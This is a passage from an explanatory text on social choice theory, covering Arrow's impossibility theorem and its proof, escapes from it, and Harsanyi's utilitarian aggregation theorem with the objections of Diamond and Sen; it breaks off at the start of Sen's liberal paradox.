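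The story does not quite fit the condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. IIA concerns changes in preferences over a fixed list of candidates, whereas a candidate's death changes the list and leaves preferences the same. To adapt Arrow's numbers to IIA, suppose y lives, but the first two voters come to think less of y and now rank the candidates x, z, w, y. Then x and z both have 10 points. Candidate x has lost its lead over z although nobody has changed their mind about x and z, which violates IIA.

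This result is less obviously absurd. By Borda's reasoning, y's move is evidence that the first two voters now see a narrower gap between x and z. Arrow thought such evidence could have no meaning in comparisons between people.

Arrow gave two further arguments for IIA. In 1963 he wrote that one can hope to observe people's preferences among available alternatives, but not among unavailable ones. In 1950 he had imagined a world with only bread and wine, in which everyone accepts as fair a distribution that gives wine-lovers more wine and less bread than abstainers. If all the wine were then destroyed, Arrow felt that the wine-lovers should not get more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration". He called this a value judgment, and he admitted that IIA was more open to doubt than his other conditions when the orders represent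 tastes.

IIA allows a rule to treat different pairs differently. A town could decide between the library and the park by simple majority but require two-thirds support before ranking the pool above either.

### How familiar rules fail

Each of the familiar rules breaks at least one condition:

| Rule | Condition it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting on pairs | Social ordering | Condorcet's three voters produce a cycle |
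| Borda count | IIA | x loses a lead over z when two voters move y down |
| Plurality | IIA and the Pareto principle | See below |
| A fixed religious code | Pareto principle | Sunday trading stays forbidden though all want it |
| Dictatorship | Non-dictatorship | One person's ranking is always society's |

Plurality ranks candidates by their number of first places. In Borda's election with 21 voters, A had 8 first places, B had 7 and C had 6. If C's six supporters, who all ranked B second and A third, move B above C, B has 13 first places and overtakes A. No voter has changed their ranking of A and B, so plurality breaks IIA. It also breaks the Pareto principle. If everyone ranks A first, B second and C third, B and C tie with no first places, although everyone prefers B to C.

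Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. With only two alternatives it meets that one too, since a cycle needs at least three. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives and any finite number of people greater than one, no rule meets all five conditions. He called this the "possibility theorem", though most people now call it the impossibility theorem.

In his 1950 article, Arrow set out the proof for two people. Most of it goes into showing that if one person ever prevailed over the other on a single pair of alternatives, he would prevail on every pair and be a dictator. If neither is a dictator, society must therefore rank two alternatives as tied whenever the two people disagree about them. Suppose that the first person ranks the alternatives x, y, z and the second ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so society must rank x above y. They disagree about y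 and z, so these tie, and x must therefore be above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so x and z must tie, which is a contradiction.

### The proof for any number of people

The general proof works with groups. A group is *decisive* for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y, whatever anyone else thinks. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive for every pair. The proof shows that some smaller group must have the same power, then a smaller one still, until only one person is left.

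It also needs a weaker notion. A group is *almost decisive* for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all the members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. This definition does not specify how society ranks x and y when some outsiders agree with the group or are indifferent.

#### Power over one pair is power over every pair

Suppose that group G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule must handle this profile:

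| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x, then y, then z |
| Everyone else | y above both x and z, which they may rank either way or tie |

Society ranks x above y because G is almost decisive for that pair, and it ranks y above z because everyone does. By transitivity, society ranks x above z.

In this profile the members of G prefer x to z, while everyone else may rank x and z in any way. By IIA, society's ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two, so the result holds wherever they place y. Society must therefore rank x above z whenever the members of G do, which makes G fully decisive for x over z.

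In a similar profile, the members of G rank the alternatives z, x, y, and everyone else puts both z and y above x. Society ranks z above x because everyone does, and x above y because G is almost decisive, so it ranks z above y. The outsiders may again have any opinion about z and y, so by IIA the group is decisive for z over y.

A group with power over one pair thus also has power over any pair formed by replacing either alternative with a third, and repeated replacements extend that power to every pair. For example, G's power extends from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, and then to y over x. A constitution that let the town's teachers prevail over everyone else on a single pair, say a longer or a shorter school holiday, would let them prevail on every pair whenever they agreed. In combination with the other conditions, IIA removes most of a society's freedom to treat different pairs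 differently, though it had seemed to allow this.

#### A decisive group contains a smaller one

Take a decisive group G with at least two members and split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one person in each. Consider a profile in which they and the rest of the population have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | x | y | z |
| G₂ | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

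This is Condorcet's profile, with groups in place of his three voters. Everyone in G prefers y to z, so society ranks y above z. The position of x relative to z then decides which part of G inherits its power:

- If society ranks x above z, then G₁ has prevailed against everybody else, because only its members prefer x to z.
- If society does not rank x above z, then z is at least as high as x. Since y is above z, y is above x. Only the members of G₂ prefer y to x, so G₂ has prevailed against everybody else.

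IIA implies that the part that prevailed would also prevail in any other profile in which people ranked that pair the same way. That part is therefore almost decisive for the pair, and by the first step it is decisive for every pair.

We can now start with the whole population and keep splitting. If each split is as even as possible, 20 splits are enough to get from a million people to one. That person alone is decisive, which makes them a dictator. Who it is depends on the rule, and its designers need not have intended it.

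The proof fails without independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because a group that prevails in one profile might then lose in another. Under Arrow's points system, x beat z on one set of ballots and tied with it on another, although no voter had changed their ranking of the two.

This argument is close to Sen's 1970 argument. Goldman (1998), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, sets out Sen's version, which shows that the smallest almost decisive group can have only one member. According to Cato, most proofs follow the same two steps, which go back to Arrow's second edition. Gammie, in *Theory Arrow*, wrote a version that a computer can check. Economists are still finding new ways to prove the theorem, as in *Dictatorial profiles* (2026).

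#### Why Condorcet's profile appears

If ties are ignored, a social ranking of three alternatives can be described by the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether A is above B, whether B is above C, and whether C is above A. Of the eight possible patterns of answers, six correspond to the six possible orders, and the other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. Under IIA, the social answer to each question depends only on how individuals answer that same question. The rule must therefore settle the three questions separately, but the combined answers must never form a cycle.

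In 2025 the economist Massimo D'Antoni used this way of coding rankings to prove that any rule without ties that meets the Pareto principle, IIA and non-dictatorship must produce a cycle for some profile. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, describe this proof and a later extension by two of them to rankings with ties. In this sense Arrow's theorem generalises Condorcet's paradox, because Condorcet found a cycle under majority voting and every other rule that meets these conditions also produces one for some profile.

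### Did missing comparisons cause the problem?

Arrow restated his result in terms of utility. If we exclude interpersonal comparisons, he wrote, the only satisfactory ways of getting from individual tastes to social preferences, for a wide range of individual orders, are "either imposed or dictatorial". An imposed rule, like the religious code, fixes some rankings whatever people want. He reasoned that the conditions rule out comparisons of utility because a rule that uses only orders cannot measure utility directly, and IIA stops it from estimating utility from the positions of other alternatives.

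This restatement seems to support the claim that rankings alone carry too little information for an acceptable social ordering. But the theorem establishes only that five conditions conflict, and it would fail if any one of them were dropped. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that all the conditions contribute mathematically, so calling one of them the key to the impossibility is a philosophical judgment.

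IIA combines two separate demands. Society must compare x and y using only information about x and y, and that information must consist only of each person's ranking of the two. Bentham's sum of happiness obeys the first demand but breaks the second, since it compares x and y by the amounts of happiness they bring. The Borda count breaks both, because it looks at where other alternatives stand, but it needs only people's rankings. Both methods always give a social ordering, respect unanimity and have no dictator. Someone who wants to escape the theorem can therefore add comparable utilities or make fuller use of the rankings. Blackorby and Bossert consider richer information about well-being the most promising escape. Baccelli also defends a revised form of Arrow's diagnosis, but does not think the theorem alone establishes it.

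In 1950 Arrow still held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning, and he did not conclude that economists should bring utility back. He also kept the conditions he regarded as marks of a satisfactory rule, which left unrestricted domain as the only condition to give up. He thought a society could have an acceptable rule only if its members' values were similar enough to exclude the troublesome profiles.

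Arrow thought the theorem refuted much of the welfare economics of his day. It covers every voting system based on rankings, including proportional representation, and he held that markets fail in the same way. He also used it to argue that no method of constructing a Bergson function could meet his conditions for every profile of tastes. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new social ordering need not resemble the old one in any particular way. This is an objection to IIA, which links the social orderings for different profiles. Someone who wants to rank social states only for people's actual preferences does not need such a link.

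### Restricting what people may prefer

Duncan Black had found an important restriction on preferences in 1948. Suppose three flatmates are deciding whether to heat their flat to 16, 19 or 22 degrees. From best to worst, Ann ranks the temperatures 16, 19, 22, Ben ranks them 22, 19, 16, and Cal ranks them 19, 22, 16. Each has a favourite, and likes a temperature less the further it lies from that favourite in either direction. Black called such preferences *single-peaked*.

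Majority voting gives the flatmates a transitive ordering of 19, then 22, then 16. When the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two temperatures, no profile of this kind can produce a cycle among three temperatures. Anyone who prefers 16 to 19 must have 16 as their favourite, and so also prefers 16 to 22. If a majority prefers 16 to 19, that majority also prefers 16 to 22, so 16 beats both. The same reasoning applies if a majority prefers 22 to 19, and otherwise 19 beats both. Black proved that the winner is always the favourite of the median voter, here Cal, who has as many people's favourites on one side as on the other.

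With an even number of voters, ties can keep majority voting from producing a consistent ordering. This doesn't happen if Ann leaves and Ben and Cal vote alone, since 19 ties with 22 and both beat 16. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pair of voters with the orders C, A, B and B, C, A, which are single-peaked when the alternatives are lined up as B, C, A. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. In 1980 Hervé Moulin proposed adding the vote of a "phantom" whose single-peaked ranking never changes, which makes the number of voters odd.

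Single-peaked preferences are plausible when everyone cares about one quantity, such as a temperature, the size of a budget or a candidate's position between left and right. They are less plausible when people look for different things in the same options. Arrow thought that recent debates in the US Congress had shown the voting paradox in a pure form. Congress could give no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, or aid to both public and church schools. Although these options seem to form a line from less aid to more, a supporter of church schools might prefer aid for both, then no aid, then aid for public schools only, because that would help only their competitors. An opponent of all federal spending would prefer less aid to more. If a third person supports public schools and prefers aid for them alone, then aid for both, then no aid, the three have Condorcet's profile.

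Problems of distribution are worse. Let three selfish people divide 100 pounds:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division x | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Division y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Division z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Ben and Cal prefer y to x, Ann and Cal prefer z to y, and Ann and Ben prefer x to z. Majority voting produces a cycle because two people can always gain at the expense of the third.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to this case. Arrow noted that if there is only one good and everyone is selfish, each person can have only one possible ranking, by the amount they receive. There is then only one possible profile, so IIA, which compares profiles, is satisfied automatically. A society could rank larger totals above smaller ones, and rank different divisions of the same total in any order. Such a rule respects unanimity and need not have a dictator. But people's preferences do not determine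 how to divide the 100 pounds, so somebody has to choose that order for them, as in Bergson's approach.

Discussion might also bring people's rankings closer together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and colleagues presented evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes moves groups towards single-peaked preferences. Deliberation helps most when people disagree because they have not yet agreed what the question is about. It would help Ann, Ben and Cal less because they already understand one another perfectly.

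### Asking less of the social ranking

Arrow's requirement of transitivity applies to ties as well as to strict preferences. If x ties with z, and y is above z, then y must be above x. Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet all the other conditions if only strict social preference has to be transitive. One such rule ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. For the two people in Arrow's proof, with the orders x, y, z and z, x, y, this rule puts x above y and lets z tie with both. That result violates Arrow's requirement but satisfies the weaker one.

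Arrow later wanted transitivity because it makes a group's final choice independent of how the group divides up the alternatives while choosing. Charles Plott proved in 1973 that the weaker requirement, transitive strict preference, is also enough to ensure this.

However, Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule made available in this way is an *oligarchy*. A group of individuals gets its way whenever all its members agree, and each member can prevent society from ranking x above y by preferring y to x. A dictatorship is the special case in which the group has one member. Gibbard named these rules after the *liberum veto*, the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block legislation.

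The proof of Arrow's theorem shows why oligarchies can arise when only strict social preference has to be transitive. The first step uses only strict preferences, so a group that is decisive over one pair of alternatives is still decisive over every pair. The second step, which divides a decisive group in two and shows that one part is decisive, also needs ties to be transitive. If y is above z but z only ties with x, y need not be above x, so neither part need be decisive. The repeated division can therefore stop before it reaches one person.

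A society that relaxes the condition must then choose how many oligarchs to have. If there are only a few, they can overrule everyone else whenever they agree. If everyone is an oligarch, the rule treats people equally but rarely ranks one option above another, because a single objector produces a tie. Judging policies by Pareto improvements alone already had this weakness, and calling the undecided cases ties does not help to decide them.

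### Infinitely many people

The proof reaches a dictator because a decisive group in a finite population can shrink only until one person is left. With an infinite population, a rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions and have no dictator. Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under such a rule, either the even-numbered people or the odd-numbered people are decisive. If the even-numbered people are, then either the multiples of four or the remaining even numbers are decisive, and the splitting can continue without end. No finite group is decisive, so if everyone except the first million people prefers x to y, society ranks x above y whatever the first million prefer.

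Mathematicians call such a collection of decisive groups a nonprincipal ultrafilter. Proving that one exists requires part of the axiom of choice, a principle that allows infinitely many selections at once without a procedure for making them. Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, discuss what this means for economics, where infinite populations come up in theories about all future generations. The axiom guarantees that a suitable rule exists but does not determine whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered individuals are decisive, so nobody could use the rule to count votes. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, who studied the infinite case in 1972, wrote of "invisible dictators".

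Fatalini and Serafin also compare this problem with ranking infinite streams of utility, where utilities can be compared across generations. They prove that such streams can be ranked in a way that respects Pareto improvements and is indifferent when finitely many generations trade places, even in a mathematical universe that has no voting rule of Arrow's kind. Ranking the streams still requires some of the axiom of choice, but less than combining bare preference orders does.

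Whether this escape from Arrow's theorem matters to actual societies depends on why someone studies infinite ones. Tadeusz Litak, whose view Fatalini and Serafin discuss, thinks that results about infinite populations belong in economics only if they help us understand the large finite populations that the infinite ones represent. By that test the escape is worthless, because a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions has a dictator in every finite population, however large.

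## Harsanyi's route from choices under risk to a sum of utilities, 1953 onwards

Arrow's proof concerns rankings of outcomes that are certain, but people also have preferences between risks. Someone may prefer a safe job to a coin toss between a better job and unemployment, and we could not tell this from her ranking of the three outcomes. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi used such preferences to argue that social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities. Robbins and Arrow thought economists had no scientific basis for adding these up.

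### Utilities from lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive cardinal utility from preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list the four axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for this. Completeness and transitivity are the familiar requirements, applied to lotteries. Under independence, someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both. Under continuity, if she prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, then she prefers some mixture of the first and third to the second, and prefers the second to some other mixture of the first and third.

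Suppose Ann is choosing where to spend a week, and prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to a city, and a city to home. We can give the sea a utility of 1 and home 0. To find the number for the mountains, we offer her a choice between the mountains and a lottery that gives her the sea with probability p and home otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and the mountains if p is close to 0, and at one value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.8, the mountains have a utility of 0.8. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.3 for the city.

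We can also use these numbers to predict how Ann ranks other lotteries. For example, a coin toss could decide whether she gets the mountains or the city. Ann finds the mountains exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of the sea, and the city exactly as good as a 0.3 chance, so the axioms let us substitute these lotteries for the two holidays. The coin toss is then equivalent to a 0.55 chance of the sea, since 0.55 is the average of 0.8 and 0.3. In general, a lottery's utility is its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

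Ann's numbers are cardinal because only changes to their unit and zero point keep the lottery averages right. Squaring them gives 1, 0.64, 0.09 and 0, which preserves her ranking of the holidays but gets the lotteries wrong. The lottery that she finds exactly as good as the mountains now averages 0.8, while the mountains score 0.64. The gaps between the numbers therefore have a meaning, which Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains in terms of choices. The step from the city to the mountains (0.5) is larger than the step from the mountains to the sea (0.2), which means that Ann prefers the mountains for certain to a coin toss between the sea and the city.

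Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility thus comes from a preference order alone, although the order covers many more alternatives than before. Income and its square root are interchangeable as measures of Pareto's ordinal utility but not of vNM utility, since only the square root fits someone who turns down an even bet of 50 pounds. Arrow and later the philosopher John Rawls objected that vNM utilities reflect only people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

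### An observer who might be anyone

In 1953 Harsanyi applied these attitudes to moral judgments. He argued that moral judgments should be impartial, and that people judge impartially if they choose between societies without knowing which member they will be. If they have an equal chance of being each person and obey the vNM axioms, they will rank societies by the average of the members' utilities, which is equivalent to ranking by the sum when the population size is fixed. For example, they will prefer a society whose three members have utilities of 9, 5 and 1, an average of 5, to one in which all three have 4. Rawls also had people choose without knowing their place in society, but he rejected the use of probabilities and had them judge each society by its worst position. By that rule, they would choose the society in which everyone has 4.

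The economist William Vickrey had sketched the same idea in one paragraph in 1945. Vickrey's observer doesn't know what income he will have, but he keeps his own tastes. In 1955 Harsanyi required the observer to judge each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it, since otherwise a teetotal observer would see no value in other people's wine. The observer must then compare being Ann, with Ann's tastes, to being Ben, with Ben's tastes. The study of such preferences became a research programme of its own.

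Harsanyi thought that averaging utilities followed from rationality "without any additional ethical postulates" (quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*). But Mongin's *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001) finds that the argument needs three assumptions besides the vNM axioms. Observers must treat their ignorance of who they will be as an equal chance of being anyone, they must adopt each person's own ranking when imagining themselves in that person's place, and they must all agree when comparing one person's place with another's.

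Not knowing who one will be is different from having an equal chance of being anyone, so the assumption about ignorance needs its own defence. The assumption of agreement is also doubtful, even for observers who know all the facts. In Mongin's altered version of a fable by La Fontaine, a banker would prefer to be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would prefer to be rich and worried like the banker. Without agreement, each observer still ranks societies by an average of utilities, but the utilities differ between observers.

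### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also gave an argument that needs no imaginary observer. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

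It follows that social utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant b, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where the a's are the weights.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two people. Number Ann's and Ben's utilities from 0 to 1, and write W(a, b) for the social utility of an outcome that gives Ann a and Ben b. Set W(0, 0) at zero. Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
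|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets a, Ben gets b | Both get 0 |
| Apart | Ann gets a, Ben gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Ben gets b |

In both tosses Ann's expected utility is a/2 and Ben's is b/2. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so half of W(a, b) equals half of W(a, 0) plus half of W(0, b). Doubling both sides gives W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Social utility is therefore the sum of a part that depends only on Ann's utility and a part that depends only on Ben's.

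The last step is to show that each part is a straight line. With Ben at 0 throughout, Ann is indifferent between getting a for certain and getting 1 with probability a and otherwise 0. Society must be indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same argument for Ben gives W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1), so W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

This sketch, which follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, assumes that Ann's and Ben's outcomes can occur in any combination. Harsanyi's proof relied on a similar assumption, which he did not state until 1992, but later proofs do not need it.

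Ann's weight is W(1, 0), the social utility of an outcome that is best for her and worst for Ben. Harsanyi's assumptions don't determine its size. It can even be zero or negative, since a society that always opposed Ann would still be indifferent whenever everyone was. We can choose positive weights if society must also prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Fleurbaey and Mongin state in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) that the weights are unique only when no person's utility function is a combination of the others'. For example, if Ann and Ben have the same utility function, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same social ranking as 2 and 0, or 3 and −1.

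The weights depend on the scale chosen for each person's utility, so they don't measure how much anything matters to Ann compared with Ben. If we number Ann's scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, her weight falls to a tenth. With suitable units we can make every positive weight equal to 1, so writing W as a plain sum does not show that society treats people equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle to ensure equal treatment, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This principle assumes that levels of welfare can be compared between people. Others set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, a method called relative utilitarianism.

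As in Bergson's approach, someone still has to decide how much Ann's gains count against Ben's losses. But the theorem limits that decision, because with two people, fixing the ratio of the weights in one conflict settles every other conflict between them.

### What happens to Arrow's conditions

Harsanyi starts from people's actual preferences rather than seeking a rule for every possible profile. He therefore drops unrestricted domain and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which relates the social rankings for different profiles. (The vNM axiom of independence is a different condition, about mixing lotteries.) He demands more of the social ordering, which must now cover lotteries and satisfy all four vNM axioms. Respect for unanimity also extends to lotteries. Harsanyi's assumptions do not exclude a dictator, since everyone except Ann could have a weight of zero. But if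 Ben's weight is positive, society will prefer a large gain for Ben to a small enough gain for Ann.

A rule that covers every profile faces Arrow's problem again. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that limiting people to vNM preferences is not enough to escape it. The rule must also use what those preferences reveal about the gaps between alternatives, which IIA forbids.

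For example, suppose Ann ranks three alternatives x, y, z from best to worst, and Ben ranks them z, y, x. Each person's best alternative scores 1 and their worst scores 0, while y scores 0.9 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. The sums are 1.4 for y and 1 for each of the others. If y's score for Ann falls to 0.3, its total falls to 0.8 and x overtakes it. Ann and Ben still rank x and y as they did before, so the rule breaks IIA.

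A planner would want this sensitivity in Pearce's kindergarten example. Peitler and Schlag add four alternatives. In each, one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. If one of these four would accept hardly any risk of death for one more toy, that child must place x and y very close together near the top of the scale. For the fifth child, x is fatal and y is not. Under IIA, the planner would have to ignore this information when choosing between x and y.

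### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society's preferences need not satisfy the independence axiom. His example used only utilities of 1 and 0, which a kidney transplant can illustrate. A hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Ben need it equally. Each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. If the hospital gives it to Ann, the sum is 1. If it tosses a coin, each has an expected utility of one half, and the sum is again 1. Under Harsanyi's axioms, society is indifferent between the two, but Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

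The independence axiom implies the same indifference without adding up utilities. If it is equally good for Ann or Ben to have the kidney, then giving each of them an even chance is exactly as good as giving it to Ann for certain. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals, who may care only about what they end up with, but thought that for society the way the choice is made also matters. Sen developed this criticism in 1970, according to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994).

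Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from his paper's title. He thought that people should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality when they decide for others than when they decide for themselves. His impartial observer would not care about the toss either, because with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben, she has one chance in two of getting the kidney whether or not the hospital tosses a coin.

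This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Diamond denied that rationality requires a society to obey the axiom, and the observer's chance of being Ben is imaginary, whereas the coin would give Ben a real chance. Harsanyi's defenders have a stronger reply if they describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss may be less bad for Ben than never having had a chance, and the sum of utilities can then reflect that difference. But if we may answer every objection to the axiom this way, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

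Diamond's view also has a difficulty. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the hospital can again either give her the kidney or toss a coin. To avoid tossing for ever, the hospital must hold that Ben has already had his chance, so the value of an outcome depends partly on past chances. That seems natural as a claim about fairness, but it departs from Harsanyi's framework.

Equality raises a separate problem, for the assumption about unanimity. Suppose one coin toss saves either both patients or neither, while another decides which of them gets a single kidney. Each patient has one chance in two under either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and society must be indifferent too. But the patients are sure to end up equal after the first toss and unequal after the second. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*,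 accepts that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject unanimity over lotteries. That person would reject the comparison that produced the sum, which treats the two kinds of toss as equally good.

### Does vNM utility measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism. Sen disagreed, because utilitarians want to add up amounts of welfare, while von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are numbers that summarise preferences between lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote Sen's verdict that Harsanyi's theorem yields "only linearity", and his later complaint that there is "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum.

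Suppose that welfare comes in definite, comparable amounts and that everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. With equal weights, the two sums can disagree:

| Welfare of Ann and Ben | Sum of welfare | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| (36, 36) | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare chooses (100, 0) over (36, 36), but Harsanyi's society chooses (36, 36) while satisfying all of his assumptions. People are cautious about risk here because their utility is the square root of their welfare. An even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so it is only as good as a sure 25, although its average welfare is 50.

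Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a curve of this shape leads to *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. On their reading, the theorem's main contribution is to link society's attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk for an individual. To reach utilitarianism, they need a further premise, which Broome named Bernoulli's Hypothesis. It holds that one lottery is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. This would make a double-or-nothing gamble on welfare as good as keeping what one has, which Broome admits is implausible at first sight.

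John Weymark made the related point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) that people's preferences need not be represented by vNM utilities. If we square everyone's utilities, we get the same social ranking by summing the square roots of the new numbers, so the plain sum reflects a choice of notation.

Harsanyi complained that Sen would have us choose policies by adding up vNM utilities while refusing to call them welfare. He called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". The complaint misses Sen's point, because if welfare has its own scale, separate from vNM utility, as in the table, then adding up welfare leads to a different choice of policy than adding up vNM utilities.

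Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a better reply. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of lotteries. They suppose that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's assumptions. They prove that, given enough variety in people's situations, each person's welfare must be a vNM utility. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

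The square-root example shows how the proof works. The distributions (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) have the same total, so a classical utilitarian must rank them equally. Ranking the first two equally requires equal weights on the square roots, but equal weights put (50, 50) ahead by about 14.1 to 10. So no classical utilitarian can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions if people's vNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare.

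A utilitarian could respond by giving up unanimity over lotteries. For example, Ann and Ben might face a choice between a sure 36 each and a single coin toss that gives both of them 100 or both of them 0. They both prefer the sure thing, which gives each an expected vNM utility of 6 rather than 5. Someone who maximises expected total welfare chooses the toss against both their preferences, because its expected total is 100 rather than 72. Fleurbaey and Mongin allow that people may reject the vNM axioms or unanimity on their merits. They claim only to have refuted the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

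### What could fix the scale

Greaves questions an assumption that Sen shares with Fleurbaey and Mongin, that welfare has a cardinal measure independent of lotteries. She compares welfare to the size of cubic packages. We can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suggests that before decision theory, talk of one improvement in welfare being twice as large as another was similarly indeterminate. If so, Harsanyi could make such talk precise by measuring welfare with vNM utility, and show that his assumptions then imply utilitarianism, at least in a weighted form.

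On this view, the table's welfare figures mean nothing until someone explains what makes a welfare level of 100 four times as high as one of 25. Sen thought introspection could supply such figures, and he imagined a speaker who defends them as "my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Greaves replies that being willing to use a word does not guarantee that it has a definite meaning.

Greaves also considers fixing the scale by counting the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, as Edgeworth proposed, or by measuring whatever process in the brain underlies happiness. But nothing ensures that equal numbers of steps, or equal changes in that process, matter equally to the person. Preferences between lotteries at least reflect how much a change matters. She is tentative about the history of the word "well-being", but she thinks that whether vNM utility really is welfare is only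 a question about the meaning of words. If she is right, a utilitarian and a prioritarian who accept Harsanyi's assumptions and the same weights will both choose (36, 36) and differ only in what they call the numbers.

Her case is weaker if people can compare improvements directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method in which people rank exchanges, judging for example whether swapping y for x is better than swapping w for z. With enough consistent judgments, we could build a cardinal scale without mentioning risk, and that scale might not be a linear function of vNM utility. The answer to Sen's question would then not depend on our choice of definition.

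Suppose that we can compare levels of welfare between people and that Ann is more cautious than Ben. Then no choice of weights treats the two alike at every level, even if gaps in welfare have no independent size. For example, number the levels so that Ben's vNM utility equals his level, and suppose that Ann's is the square root of hers. With equal weights, society prefers Ben at level 100 and Ann at 0 to the reverse, by 100 to 10. Multiplying Ann's weight by ten makes those two outcomes equally good, but society then prefers Ann at 25 and Ben at 0 to the reverse, by 50 to 25.

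Impartiality and Harsanyi's assumptions together therefore require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, although real people's attitudes differ. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find this consequence incredible. Harsanyi's defenders can avoid the difficulty by letting the individual rankings record how good each lottery is for a person, whatever she prefers. Greaves reads the theorem this way, as do Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. But the theorem then no longer starts from people's preference orders, and someone has to judge how good each lottery is for each person before aggregating.

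## More impossibility results, 1970 to 1977

Harsanyi avoided Arrow's conclusion by using more information about preferences than rankings of sure outcomes contain. During the 1970s, economists and philosophers proved several more impossibility theorems. Better information about utility would remove some of the conflicts they identified but not others.

### Rights against unanimity

A majority can overrule someone about the colour of her own bedroom walls, and so can a sum of utilities. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked whether a rule could leave such personal matters to the individual and still respect unanimous preferences. He imposed three conditions:

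- The rule gives a result for every profile.
- Society ranks x above y if everyone prefers x to y.
- At least two people each have a personal pair of alternatives, which society must rank as that person does, whichever way that is.

Sen called the last condition *minimal liberalism* and proved that no rule meets all three. He did not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and he required only that strict social preference have no cycles, which is weaker than requiring a transitive social ordering.

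His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Two men, Prude and Lewd, rank three outcomes:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
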